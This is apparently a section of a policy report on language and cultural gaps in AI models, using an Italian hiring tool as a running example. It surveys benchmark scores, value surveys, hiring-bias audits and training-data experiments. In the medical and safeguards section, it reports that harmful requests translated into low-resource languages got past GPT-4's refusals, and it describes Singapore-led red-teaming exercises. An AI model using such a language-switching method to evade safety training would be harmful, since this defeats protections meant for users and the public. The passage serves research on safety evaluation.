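| Italian | 95.6% | 95.0% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| German | 94.0% | 92.5% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Hindi | 89.3% | 80.1% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 85.9% | 72.9% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 83.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 64.9% | 46.1% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

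In Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa, the shortfall shrank from 35.1% to 6.4% between the two Sonnet models, and from 53.9% to 13% between the two Haiku models, Anthropic's smallest. The comparison is rough because the older scores come from a different translation of MMLU, and Anthropic let the 2026 models reason at maximum effort before they answered. These differences may explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

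OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a similar gap for the small model GPT-4o mini, which answered 93.9% of a set of easy science questions correctly in English, 58.5% in Hausa and 42.7% in Amharic.

A model can score almost as well in another language as in English and still make noticeably more errors. Suppose a model answers 94% of questions correctly in English (an invented figure) and reaches 98.5% of that score in Yoruba. It then gets about 92.6% right, so its errors rise from 6 to about 7.4 per hundred questions, an increase of almost a quarter. If a smaller model gets 90% right in English and reaches 87% of that score in Yoruba, its errors more than double, from 10 to about 22 per hundred.

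Developers often publish only averages, which are even less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an average of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU and adds that output quality varies by language. If a model scored 40 points lower in one language than in the other 41, its average would fall by less than one point.

Independent tests also show small gaps between widely spoken languages. In Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite* comparison, which uses a shorter version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest average, at 93.2%. Artificial Analysis gives the same model 95 in English and 94 in Hindi.

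However, picking one of a few answers is easier than writing a good text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate texts through a sequence of languages and back again, and scored the results. On a subset of 200 examples, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 for sequences of languages with plenty of online text and 79.4 for those with little. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. Errors accumulate along a sequence, so one translation would lose less than these scores suggest. But if a hiring tool writes reasons for its scores, a multiple-choice exam wouldn't show whether those reasons were garbled.

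*The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) found a clear gap between flagship models and compact ones with fewer than 20 billion parameters, using test material that experts adapted to each language. It warns that some popular multilingual tests may have become too easy to show this gap. A system provider that picks a small model to save money therefore can't rely on the scores of the developer's best model. Models consistently scored highest in Western European languages and much lower in languages of South Asia and Africa with few online resources.

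Anthropic's published table also omits 18 of the EU's 24 official languages, and its Portuguese figure is for Brazilian Portuguese. The missing languages include Maltese and Irish, where a gap would be less surprising than in Italian.

### What translated tests leave out

Fable 5.2's score of 99.5% in Italian means it answers almost as many of the same exam questions correctly in Italian as in English. This is weak evidence of what it knows about Italy, because a model could get every question right without knowing that "OSS" on an Italian CV stands for a care worker's qualification. Model rankings on Global-MMLU also change when only questions marked as culturally sensitive are counted.

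Translation also tends to remove the questions on which languages differ most. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, started with 109 questions written in English, which were machine-translated into 131 language varieties and corrected by native speakers. It had to drop six questions from every version. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, and at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. It also had to drop two questions about compass directions from the version in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language without words for north, south, east and west. The remaining questions make sense everywhere, so they can't reveal much about local knowledge.

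*Global PIQA* therefore has a second part that contributors wrote directly in their own languages. It has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, and the project as a whole involved more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. About 60% of the questions in this part concern something specific to a culture, such as a dish, custom or saying. One group of contributors adapted sentences they had heard from family and friends over a month. Each question in this part has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, compared with 25% on the translated questions, which have four.

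The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many open models. Some of the closed systems averaged over 90% on both parts, but the averages concealed some very low scores:

| Language | Best model's score on translated questions | Best model's score on locally written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
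| Burushaski | not tested | 59% |

In Ekpeye, the best score on the translated questions was barely above chance, which suggests that the models hardly understood the language. In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, by contrast, the best models did well on the translated questions but scored about 20 points lower on the local ones, even though guessing is more likely to succeed on the local questions. These models seem to have understood the languages but not known enough about everyday life where people speak them.

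Each language has only 100 questions, so a score of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The local questions may also be harder in some languages than in others. The researchers highlighted Lingala and Malagasy because they had the largest drops among more than a hundred languages, so chance may explain some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

The best score fell below 80% on at least one part in ten languages, none of which is an official language of the EU. The regional gaps were wider among open models, which a provider can run on its own computers. The best open model tested, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa.

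Results on local exams are more encouraging than results on local common sense. INCLUDE uses questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, so its Italian questions come from exams that people take in Italian. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the 2.7-point difference doesn't measure a gap in local knowledge, but it makes a very large gap unlikely for the average language. Exam material is also local knowledge that people write down and publish, whereas *Global PIQA* was designed partly to cover things that nearly everyone in a community knows but few people have put online.

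OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a much harder test for India, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A group of 261 Indian experts wrote the questions, on subjects from temple architecture to everyday life, and listed the points a good answer should include or avoid. A model grades the answers against those lists. According to the Indian education site Adda247, GPT-5 scored 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3% and GPT-4 Turbo 12.1%.

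The IndQA scores are far below the 93.0% that Claude Fable 5.1 achieved on MILU, a test covering ten Indian languages and English, partly because OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. The scores therefore don't show that models know only a third of what they should about India. This selection also makes the comparison between GPT-5 and its competitors somewhat unfair. IndQA is more useful for tracking progress, and it shows that a model can pass exams and still give poor answers to an expert's questions about Indian culture.

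The hiring tool probably needs both kinds of knowledge. Italian degree marks and professional titles are well documented, so a leading model is likely to know them. How a care home manager in Calabria views a two-year gap in a CV is closer to the unwritten knowledge in *Global PIQA*, and none of these tests covers it.

### Values and norms

A model may accurately describe how people in a country live and still give answers that reflect different values from theirs. Researchers usually study this by giving models questions from surveys of people. For example, one question in the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, is whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Researchers put the question to the model many times and count its answers, or read off the probability it assigns to each option. They then compare the result with people's answers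 in each country.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, agree and disagree. A model agrees 5% of the time, while 20% of people agree in one country and 70% in another (these figures are invented). The total variation distance introduced earlier is then 0.15 between the model and the first country and 0.65 between the model and the second. Averaging such distances over many questions shows which country's stated opinions the model's answers resemble most.

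The early studies found a fairly consistent pattern:

- Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The mismatch with the general public was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Training on human feedback moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people.
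- Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, with 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global polls. By default, an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't necessarily bring them closer to the speakers of those languages.
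- Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, found that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people. The correlation was −0.70, which is very strong for this kind of research.
- Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories based on ten survey questions. All five landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

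If this pattern carried over to hiring, a tool used in Calabria might prefer applicants who would impress a recruiter in California. But the surveys are weaker evidence of such a bias in hiring than they seem.

A model's answers may depend on the form of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to prefer options in particular positions or with particular labels, such as "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out this preference, the answers became close to random. A model that answers at random agrees with any yes-or-no statement half the time, so it appears to represent any country where people are evenly split.

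Models that give the same answer every time create the opposite problem. If 60% of a country's people agree with a statement and a model always agrees, the distance is 0.4, even though the model has picked the majority answer. The measure therefore penalizes the model for disagreement within the country, even when its use requires only one answer.

Later work also casts doubt on whether models have stable cultural values to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that results changed with question layout. A model's closeness to a culture on some topics didn't predict its closeness on others, and telling it to answer from a particular cultural perspective had erratic effects. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared Google's and OpenAI's models with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese.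 Better command of a language went with closer cultural agreement in Google's Gemma models but not in OpenAI's. The improvement in language scores since 2024 therefore doesn't prove that models now share local norms.

Even stable survey answers might not predict what a model does. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose, using about 14,800 possible actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The two often did not match, and the size of the gap varied considerably between models and situations. For example, a model could reject the statement that men have more right to jobs than women and still rank a man above an equally qualified woman, or do the reverse.

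It may be better to look directly at what models write for users. Anthropic did this with recent Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and found that the values they expressed varied by language. The largest difference was in the balance between warmth and rigour, with Claude leaning most towards warmth in Arabic and Hindi and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Part of the difference could arise because people ask for different things in different languages.

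This could affect a hiring tool that works in more than one language. If the South Tyrolean warehouse's tool wrote each assessment in the language of the application, the Italian ones might sound kinder than the German ones about equally good candidates, and a recruiter who read both might interview the wrong people. The company could check this by translating each application into the other language and comparing the two assessments. It would not have to decide which country's values the model reflects.

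### Unequal treatment in decisions

Audits of decisions avoid some of the problems with surveys. A researcher gives a model two versions of a case that differ only in one feature, such as the person's name, and compares the decisions. That feature must have caused any systematic difference between them.

#### Dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this method to test five language models, including GPT-4. The researchers gave the models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The stereotypes the models associated with African American English were more negative than any recorded in experiments with human participants, although the models were fairly positive when asked about African Americans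 directly. Training on human feedback had taught the models to avoid open prejudice but had not removed their hidden prejudice.

The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions, in which the models assigned speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. When the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In a similar test about sentencing for murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court would decide a case on so little evidence, so these tests show that dialect influences the models but not how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

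Similar biases exist in Europe. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sentences in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian, paired with standard German versions. All the models associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that reflected those associations. Explicitly calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than presenting text in dialect. This differs from the American result, where bias was mostly hidden.

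Most people write their CVs in the standard language, so dialect may matter little for the current hiring tool. It would matter much more if the company added a feature that scored transcripts of spoken interviews. A model may process standard Italian almost as well as English but still give a Calabrian nurse a lower score because of her dialect.

#### Names on CVs

Hiring audits have produced seemingly contradictory results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) studied tools that, like the one designed with Intesa Sanpaolo, match CVs to job descriptions by turning both into lists of numbers. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, they put names associated with different groups on more than 500 CVs and used three models to compare the CVs with more than 500 job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with White people in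 85.1% of tests, and women's names in only 11.1%.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five chat models to score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these biases could change a person's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

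The two sets of figures measure different things. The 85.1% is the share of tests in which a preference was statistically detectable, not how often White applicants were preferred to Black ones. With enough CVs, even a small preference becomes detectable. This difference in measures doesn't easily explain why the direction of the bias changed for women. That change suggests that bias depends heavily on the type of model and the task, so a provider can't assume that bias measured in other language models applies to its own product.

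#### Adding the details of a real employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that the same model can pass one hiring test and fail another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed in signs of race and gender.

With a simple prompt, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias, as earlier studies had reported. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and an instruction to be selective, such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Biases now appeared despite the instruction not to discriminate, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. In all the models and scenarios tested, any bias favoured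 Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The models could infer a candidate's race from details such as the college attended, so removing the names would not have solved the problem. Their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, and a recruiter who read it would probably not have noticed the bias. Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the models' internal activity.

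The direction of the bias surprised many people who expected models to repeat employers' usual prejudices. It is still unfair to a qualified man who misses an interview because of his sex, and a company can't assume that its next model will have the same bias.

The details added in the experiment are part of the setting of use, so they affect whether test data are representative. Even if the CVs had been a perfect sample of the applicants, a test with a simplified prompt would still have given the wrong answer. For the software company, 300 well-chosen applications aren't enough if it tests the model on them without the instructions, job advertisements and selection rules that its customers will use.

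All these hiring audits concern race and gender as Americans understand them. None tests whether a model undervalues a nursing degree from Romania or an Italian CV with a Moroccan surname. A company could test for this equally well with the same methods, by changing only the surname or the country of training, but it can't predict the results from the existing figures.

### Medical questions and safeguards

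Medical studies show why it helps to separate language from place. *Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. On average, correctness was about 18% lower in the other languages than in English. The main model was GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared. Judging by later exam scores, the gap in these three languages is probably much smaller in leading models, though exam questions are tidier than patients' questions.

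AfriMed-QA (Olatunji et al., 2025) contains about 15,000 medical questions in English from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The researchers tested 30 models and found that they did worse on the multiple-choice questions than on similar ones from American medical licensing exams. The models' scores also varied between specialties and countries. Both sets of questions are in English, so better translation can't close the gap. Doctors in Lagos and Boston see different diseases and have different drugs and equipment, so the same symptoms can call for different decisions.

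The same distinction applies to safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests or avoid offensive answers. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 almost always refused the English versions, but the researchers got harmful answers to 79% of the requests by trying several such languages. The safeguards failed because of the language, since the requests were the same. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer et al., 2025) still found a large gap in capability and safety between a few dominant languages and many others.

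Other failures involve content that only local people would recognise as harmful. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority organised a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Participants from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Claude and Llama, in English and in their own languages. They recorded more successful attempts in the regional languages than in English, but this count is not a failure rate because it also depends on how often they tried in each language. The exercise was more useful for finding stereotypes about local ethnic groups, regions and occupations that an American test set would not include.

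A later exercise, also led by Singapore, made the languages easier to compare. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that government institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages, including French and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and also varied by type of harm. The institutes compared the grades that AI models gave the answers with those of human reviewers, and found that the AI grades' reliability varied in the same ways. A company that uses a model to check its tool's output in a less common language could therefore miss failures because the checking model is weak in the same areas as the tool.

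### Which gaps matter for a high-risk use

For an Italian hiring tool built on a leading model, the general language gap is probably too small to matter. Fable 5.2 loses 0.5% of its English score in Italian, and even Haiku 5.5 loses only 2.3%. A badly worded scoring rule could easily do more damage than that. The gap is likely to be too small to matter in French, German and Spanish as well. For official languages without published results, such as Maltese, the provider would have to measure the gap.

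Language gaps still matter in the EU because some people affected by high-risk systems don't speak EU languages. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. An applicant from the Democratic Republic of the Congo might give evidence in Lingala. The best model answered 72% of everyday local questions correctly in that language, when guessing would have given 50%. If a system misunderstood an ordinary detail of her life, an official might think she had invented it, and she could be sent back as a result.

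How closely a model's survey answers match a country's is not a good basis for approving or rejecting it for a high-risk use. Gaps matter more if the system makes open-ended judgements, such as whether a candidate has the right attitude, than if it checks for a nursing licence. In either case, the provider would learn more from the system's decisions than from the model's survey answers.

Even a small bias in hiring decisions can matter when few applicants are selected. A gap of 12 percentage points, the largest that Karvonen and Marks found, would break the 80% rule for selection rates mentioned earlier if a tool recommended 42% of one group and 30% of another, since 30 is only 71% of 42. A three-point gap would pass the rule at rates of 33% and 30% but break it at 8% and 5%, where the ratio is 63%. Hiring tools will often work at rates this low, because popular jobs attract many applicants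 for few places.

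## Whether unrepresentative training data cause the gaps

A rule about training data makes the most sense if gaps in the data cause gaps in performance. The two tend to occur together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Raman and colleagues write that programs that detect melanoma are more accurate on lighter skin because lighter-skinned patients supplied most of the training images.

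A language with little text online may also have its own script, and companies may put less effort into serving its speakers. Any of these three factors could cause a performance gap. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers change the training data and compare the resulting models.

### Taking facts out of the data

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, trained a small English model further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with five similar answers to choose from. The model got 46.6% right. When they repeated the training without any sentence that mentioned the subjects of those facts, accuracy fell to 32.4%. A model with no Persian training scored 26.0%, so removing those sentences eliminated about two-thirds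 of the improvement from Persian training. Removing a similar amount of other text made no real difference (47.2%), so the missing facts caused the drop.

The model still answered many of these questions correctly in English but often got them wrong in Persian. Of the general facts it got right in English, it also got 41.5% right in Persian. For facts about Persian culture, the figure was 25.0%, no better than for the model without Persian. The subjects of the general facts typically appeared about 196,000 times in the English text, and the subjects of the Persian cultural facts 284 times. When training data include little text in the local language, a model therefore has few other chances to learn local facts, because text in other languages rarely mentions them.

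The model had only 572 million parameters (weights), far fewer than a leading model, and Persian has a different script from English. The experiment is good evidence that data gaps can cause performance gaps, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for Italian in a leading model.

### What carries over from one language to another

Transfer is possible because a model uses largely the same weights for all its languages. If it learns from English text that a CV usually lists the latest job first, the change to its weights may also help it read an Italian CV. But software first splits text into tokens and replaces each with a number. English and Persian share almost no tokens, so the model has to work out from context that two different numbers refer to the same thing.

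In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a fact in one language helps a model answer questions about it in another. They invented 2,048 facts, mostly about imaginary entities such as companies, and inserted them into the training text a controlled number of times in each language. In a small English-Arabic model, a mention in one language helped with questions in the other only 0.9% as much as a mention in the language of the question. In a model with seven billion parameters the figure was 5.9%, so a hundred mentions in one language helped about as much as six in the other.

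They then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens. Facts did not transfer between the copies at all, although the grammar and vocabulary were identical. When they made matching tokens share half of their internal representation, a mention of a fact in one copy helped the model learn it in the other copy 82.7% as much as a mention in that other copy did.

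Italian should benefit more from English than Arabic does, because Italian and English share an alphabet and many names. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 774 training runs, measured or estimated how much 38 languages help or hinder one another. Pairs with the same script interfered with each other less than those with different scripts. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison.

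Adding another language can work better than training on the target language alone. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) used about a thousand training runs to look for the best mixture for a model meant to work in Arabic, with only 200 million tokens of unique Arabic text to train on. For their largest model, with 1.43 billion parameters, the best mixture was 10% Arabic and 90% English. Adding English reduced that model's error in predicting Arabic text by 12.9% and raised its accuracy on Arabic science questions by 6.3 percentage points. Training only on Arabic meant repeating the same text many times, and the model began to memorise it.

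This result depends on Arabic text being scarce, and it was scarce only because the researchers restricted it. But many languages do have little text, and for them a training set with exactly representative proportions could produce a worse model. The results on the science questions also suggest that some knowledge transferred between languages, whereas Gaber and colleagues found hardly any transfer of individual facts. The most plausible explanation is that general skills and widely discussed subjects transfer much better than a fact that appears in only one language.

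The hiring tool therefore probably needs little Italian training text to compare a CV with a job description. It does need Italian text to identify what an Italian care qualification permits its holder to do, unless English pages also explain this or the software company puts it in the instructions. The number of Italian tokens in the training data is also an unreliable guide to how accurately the model answers questions about Italy. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that GPT-4 and two open models often answered questions about China, India and Japan more accurately than questions about Germany or Spain, even though they performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi.

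### What each added language costs

Languages also share a model's limited capacity. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues described what they called the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model of fixed size at first improves results for languages with little data, but after a point worsens results for all languages. Developers can respond with a larger model, more data or both.

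Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to this trade-off. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text in a given language:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the model's size, and D is the amount of training data in the given language. L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

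The estimate for φ was 0.11, so doubling the number of languages increases the second term by about 8%. The estimate for ψ was −0.04, which reduces the third term by about 3%, because text in the other languages partly substitutes for text in this one. To keep the loss constant, a developer has to expand the model and the data by the following amounts. The last row applies the same rule to a third doubling:

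| Number of languages | Model size | Total data | Data per language | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | 83% of before | × 1.96 |
| 4 times as many | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | 68% of before | × 3.8 |
| 8 times as many | × 1.64 | × 4.6 | 57% of before | × 7.5 |

If a developer trained a model on equal amounts of text in 200 languages instead of 25, each language's share of the data would fall from 4% to 0.5%. According to the formula, the model could still predict each language as well as before. The formula comes from models with at most eight billion parameters and describes how well models predict text, so it doesn't guarantee equal accuracy in scoring job applicants.

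An older formula, from *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, assumes that the loss for a family of related languages depends on that family's share of the data, regardless of which other languages are in the mixture. Longpre and colleagues found that this formula explained about 70% of the variation in results for mixtures not used to fit it, compared with 82% for their own formula, which includes transfer from other languages.

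#### Shares and amounts

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the effect of a language's share of the training data separately from the effect of its amount. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on English and 29 other languages. In one series, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so adding English reduced the data in the other languages. Once English reached about half the total, the models became worse at predicting the other languages, although their benchmark scores held up. In the other series, the researchers added English while keeping the other 29 languages at a combined 90 billion tokens. The models did hardly any worse in those languages, even when English made up 60% of the data.

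When English made up 60% of the data, the other languages had a 40% share in both series, but this amounted to 40 billion tokens in the first and 90 billion in the second. The amount of text therefore explains the results better than the share does. This supports a sufficiency standard for pretraining data over a proportional one.

The researchers also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 in a larger model while keeping the amount of English constant. Its English benchmark score fell only slightly, from 50.1% to 49.6%. They attribute the "curse" to models' limited capacity and to noisy text in some of the smaller languages, which does more damage when developers repeat it often to give those languages a larger share of the training data.

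#### An average can recover while most languages lose

The design of a model also affects the size of the gaps, even when the training data are the same. Many recent models contain sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) expanded the training of small models from 12 languages to 200 while keeping the amount of text in the original 12 the same. The loss in those 12 rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model but by only 0.014 in a model with 32 experts.

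In another comparison, they expanded a model from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times the computing power, the average loss across the original 50 returned to its earlier level, but 32 of them were still worse off. A configuration with 2.32 times the computing power restored all 50. A developer that reported only the average would have stopped adding computing power too early for most of these languages, so a rule on performance has to require separate results for each language.

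### Gaps that arise after pretraining

Training after pretraining can damage what a model has learned, so even excellent pretraining data don't guarantee a good model. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models from six families on grammar in 101 languages, before and after this later training. It made the models' grammar worse, most of all in languages with little data, and inspecting only the pretraining data would not reveal this loss.

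The data for later training may have gaps of their own. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from public data sets according to whether they had cultural content, such as a holiday, a dish or a social norm. About 65% of the pretraining sample did, compared with 12% of a set used to teach models to follow instructions and less than 1% of a set used to teach reasoning, which consisted mostly of mathematics problems. Human reviewers often disagreed about what counted as cultural, so these percentages are rough, but the decline is too steep for disagreement to explain. It is less certain that the decline harms the finished model, because training on mathematics doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned earlier about a culture.

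### General models against medical ones

Models trained specially on medical text mostly don't beat general ones at medicine, which suggests that representative data are not the main cause of good performance. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of 38 models on clinical cases, the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small general model, Qwen3-8B, had the highest average in its comparison, above several larger medical ones. In *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, which used exam questions from Italian medical education, extra training on medical text brought no notable improvement, and extra training on Italian helped only the smaller models, and only slightly.

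These comparisons, however, don't isolate the effect of the training data. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that the models also differ in design, scale and general ability. A leading general model's pretraining may well have included more medical text than all of a specialist model's extra training. The general model's success therefore doesn't show that medical data are unnecessary.

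It is fairer to compare a medical model with the general model it was built from. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two such models, and *Medmarks* (2026) also found that medical versions beat their originals. But *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.

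Specialist data can also make up for a smaller model. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), a model with seven billion parameters that was further trained on German medical text did about as well on two German medical tests as a general model with 24 billion. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models averaged 64.1% on heart and lung cases, compared with 60.0% for the leading companies' closed models, but the closed models were more consistent across specialties.

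Local data seem to matter most when the task depends on an organisation's own rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's records to sort patients' requests. It beat both a general and a medical language model with far more parameters. The comparison was uneven because neither of those had seen the hospital's data, but they could not have learned how this hospital files a request for a repeat prescription from general medical knowledge. An employer's unwritten preferences about CVs are a similar kind of information.

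### Does bias survive adaptation?

Pretraining can harm a group when the data contain too little text about the group, or when they contain plenty but much of it is prejudiced. Raman and colleagues discuss the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that bias in a pretrained model carries over into the products companies make from it.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2022 Ryan Steed and colleagues reduced the bias in language models before fine-tuning them for two classification tasks. This did little to make the finished classifiers fairer, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained the remaining disparities better than bias in the pretrained models did. In the same year, Hadi Salman and colleagues found that biases in pretrained image models could persist even after fine-tuning on debiased data. It seems that good fine-tuning data help but can't always remove the bias a model learned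 in pretraining.

Neither experiment matches the hiring tool, because the software company doesn't fine-tune its model. There are no new training examples to weaken an existing bias, so the company has to test for it directly. Cleaning the pretraining data for every possible use is also difficult. Raman and colleagues note that a model altered to avoid racist language might no longer find the old clauses in American property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a house.

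They also warn that many products built on one model can repeat the same mistake. Suppose three employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, all three will reject the same good applicant about one time in a thousand. If the tools share a model and always make the same mistakes, they will all reject one good applicant in ten. Testing each tool separately would give the same result in both cases.

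### A model whose training data represent nobody

TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, is an extreme example of good performance without representative training data. Noah Hollmann and colleagues, who described its second version in *Nature* in 2025, trained it entirely on millions of artificial tables. A program generated random cause-and-effect relationships, produced a table from them and hid some of the values, which the model learned to predict. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, it made better predictions than the established methods they compared it with.

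To use the model for hiring, the software company could give it a table of 2,000 past applicants, listing their occupation, training, experience and an expert's score, followed by the new applicants without scores. The model would find the pattern in the scored rows and use it to score the new applicants, with no change to its weights.

TabPFN's training data contain no Italians, jobs or people, so they are unrepresentative under every definition based on the data's contents. If Article 10 covers such data, those definitions might make it prohibit a tool that works very well. The tool could comply under Smith's definition, which is based on how well the trained model performs.

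TabPFN works because it learned only a general skill from the artificial tables and gets its facts about applicants from the 2,000 real rows. Those rows need to be representative, because if they include no care workers, the model has little basis for scoring one. Yet the rows don't change the model's weights, so they arguably aren't "training data" under the Act's definition. An authority that applied the definition literally would examine the artificial tables and ignore the real rows, which determine nearly all the scores.

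### Representative records of unfair decisions

Gaps can also arise when data match the population but record the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used patients' predicted healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm treated Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

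This disparity arose because the system's designers chose to predict costs, which was the wrong target, and not because the data lacked Black patients. More records of the same kind would not have removed it, since the system already predicted costs reasonably well for both groups.

The same could happen with the hiring tool. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applicants in exactly the right proportions, 800 trained in Italy and 200 trained abroad, and half of each group could do the job well. Recruiters invited 90% of the good applicants trained in Italy but only 60% of the good ones trained abroad, and nobody else (invented figures):

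| | Trained in Italy | Trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Good applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Invited by recruiters | 360 | 60 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 45% | 30% |

A model that learned these decisions perfectly would invite 45% of one group and 30% of the other, although the groups were equally good. If the company also used past invitations as the target scores in its test, the tool would appear 100% accurate for both groups. It would then pass checks of the sample's proportions and the tool's accuracy while rejecting 40% of the good applicants trained abroad.

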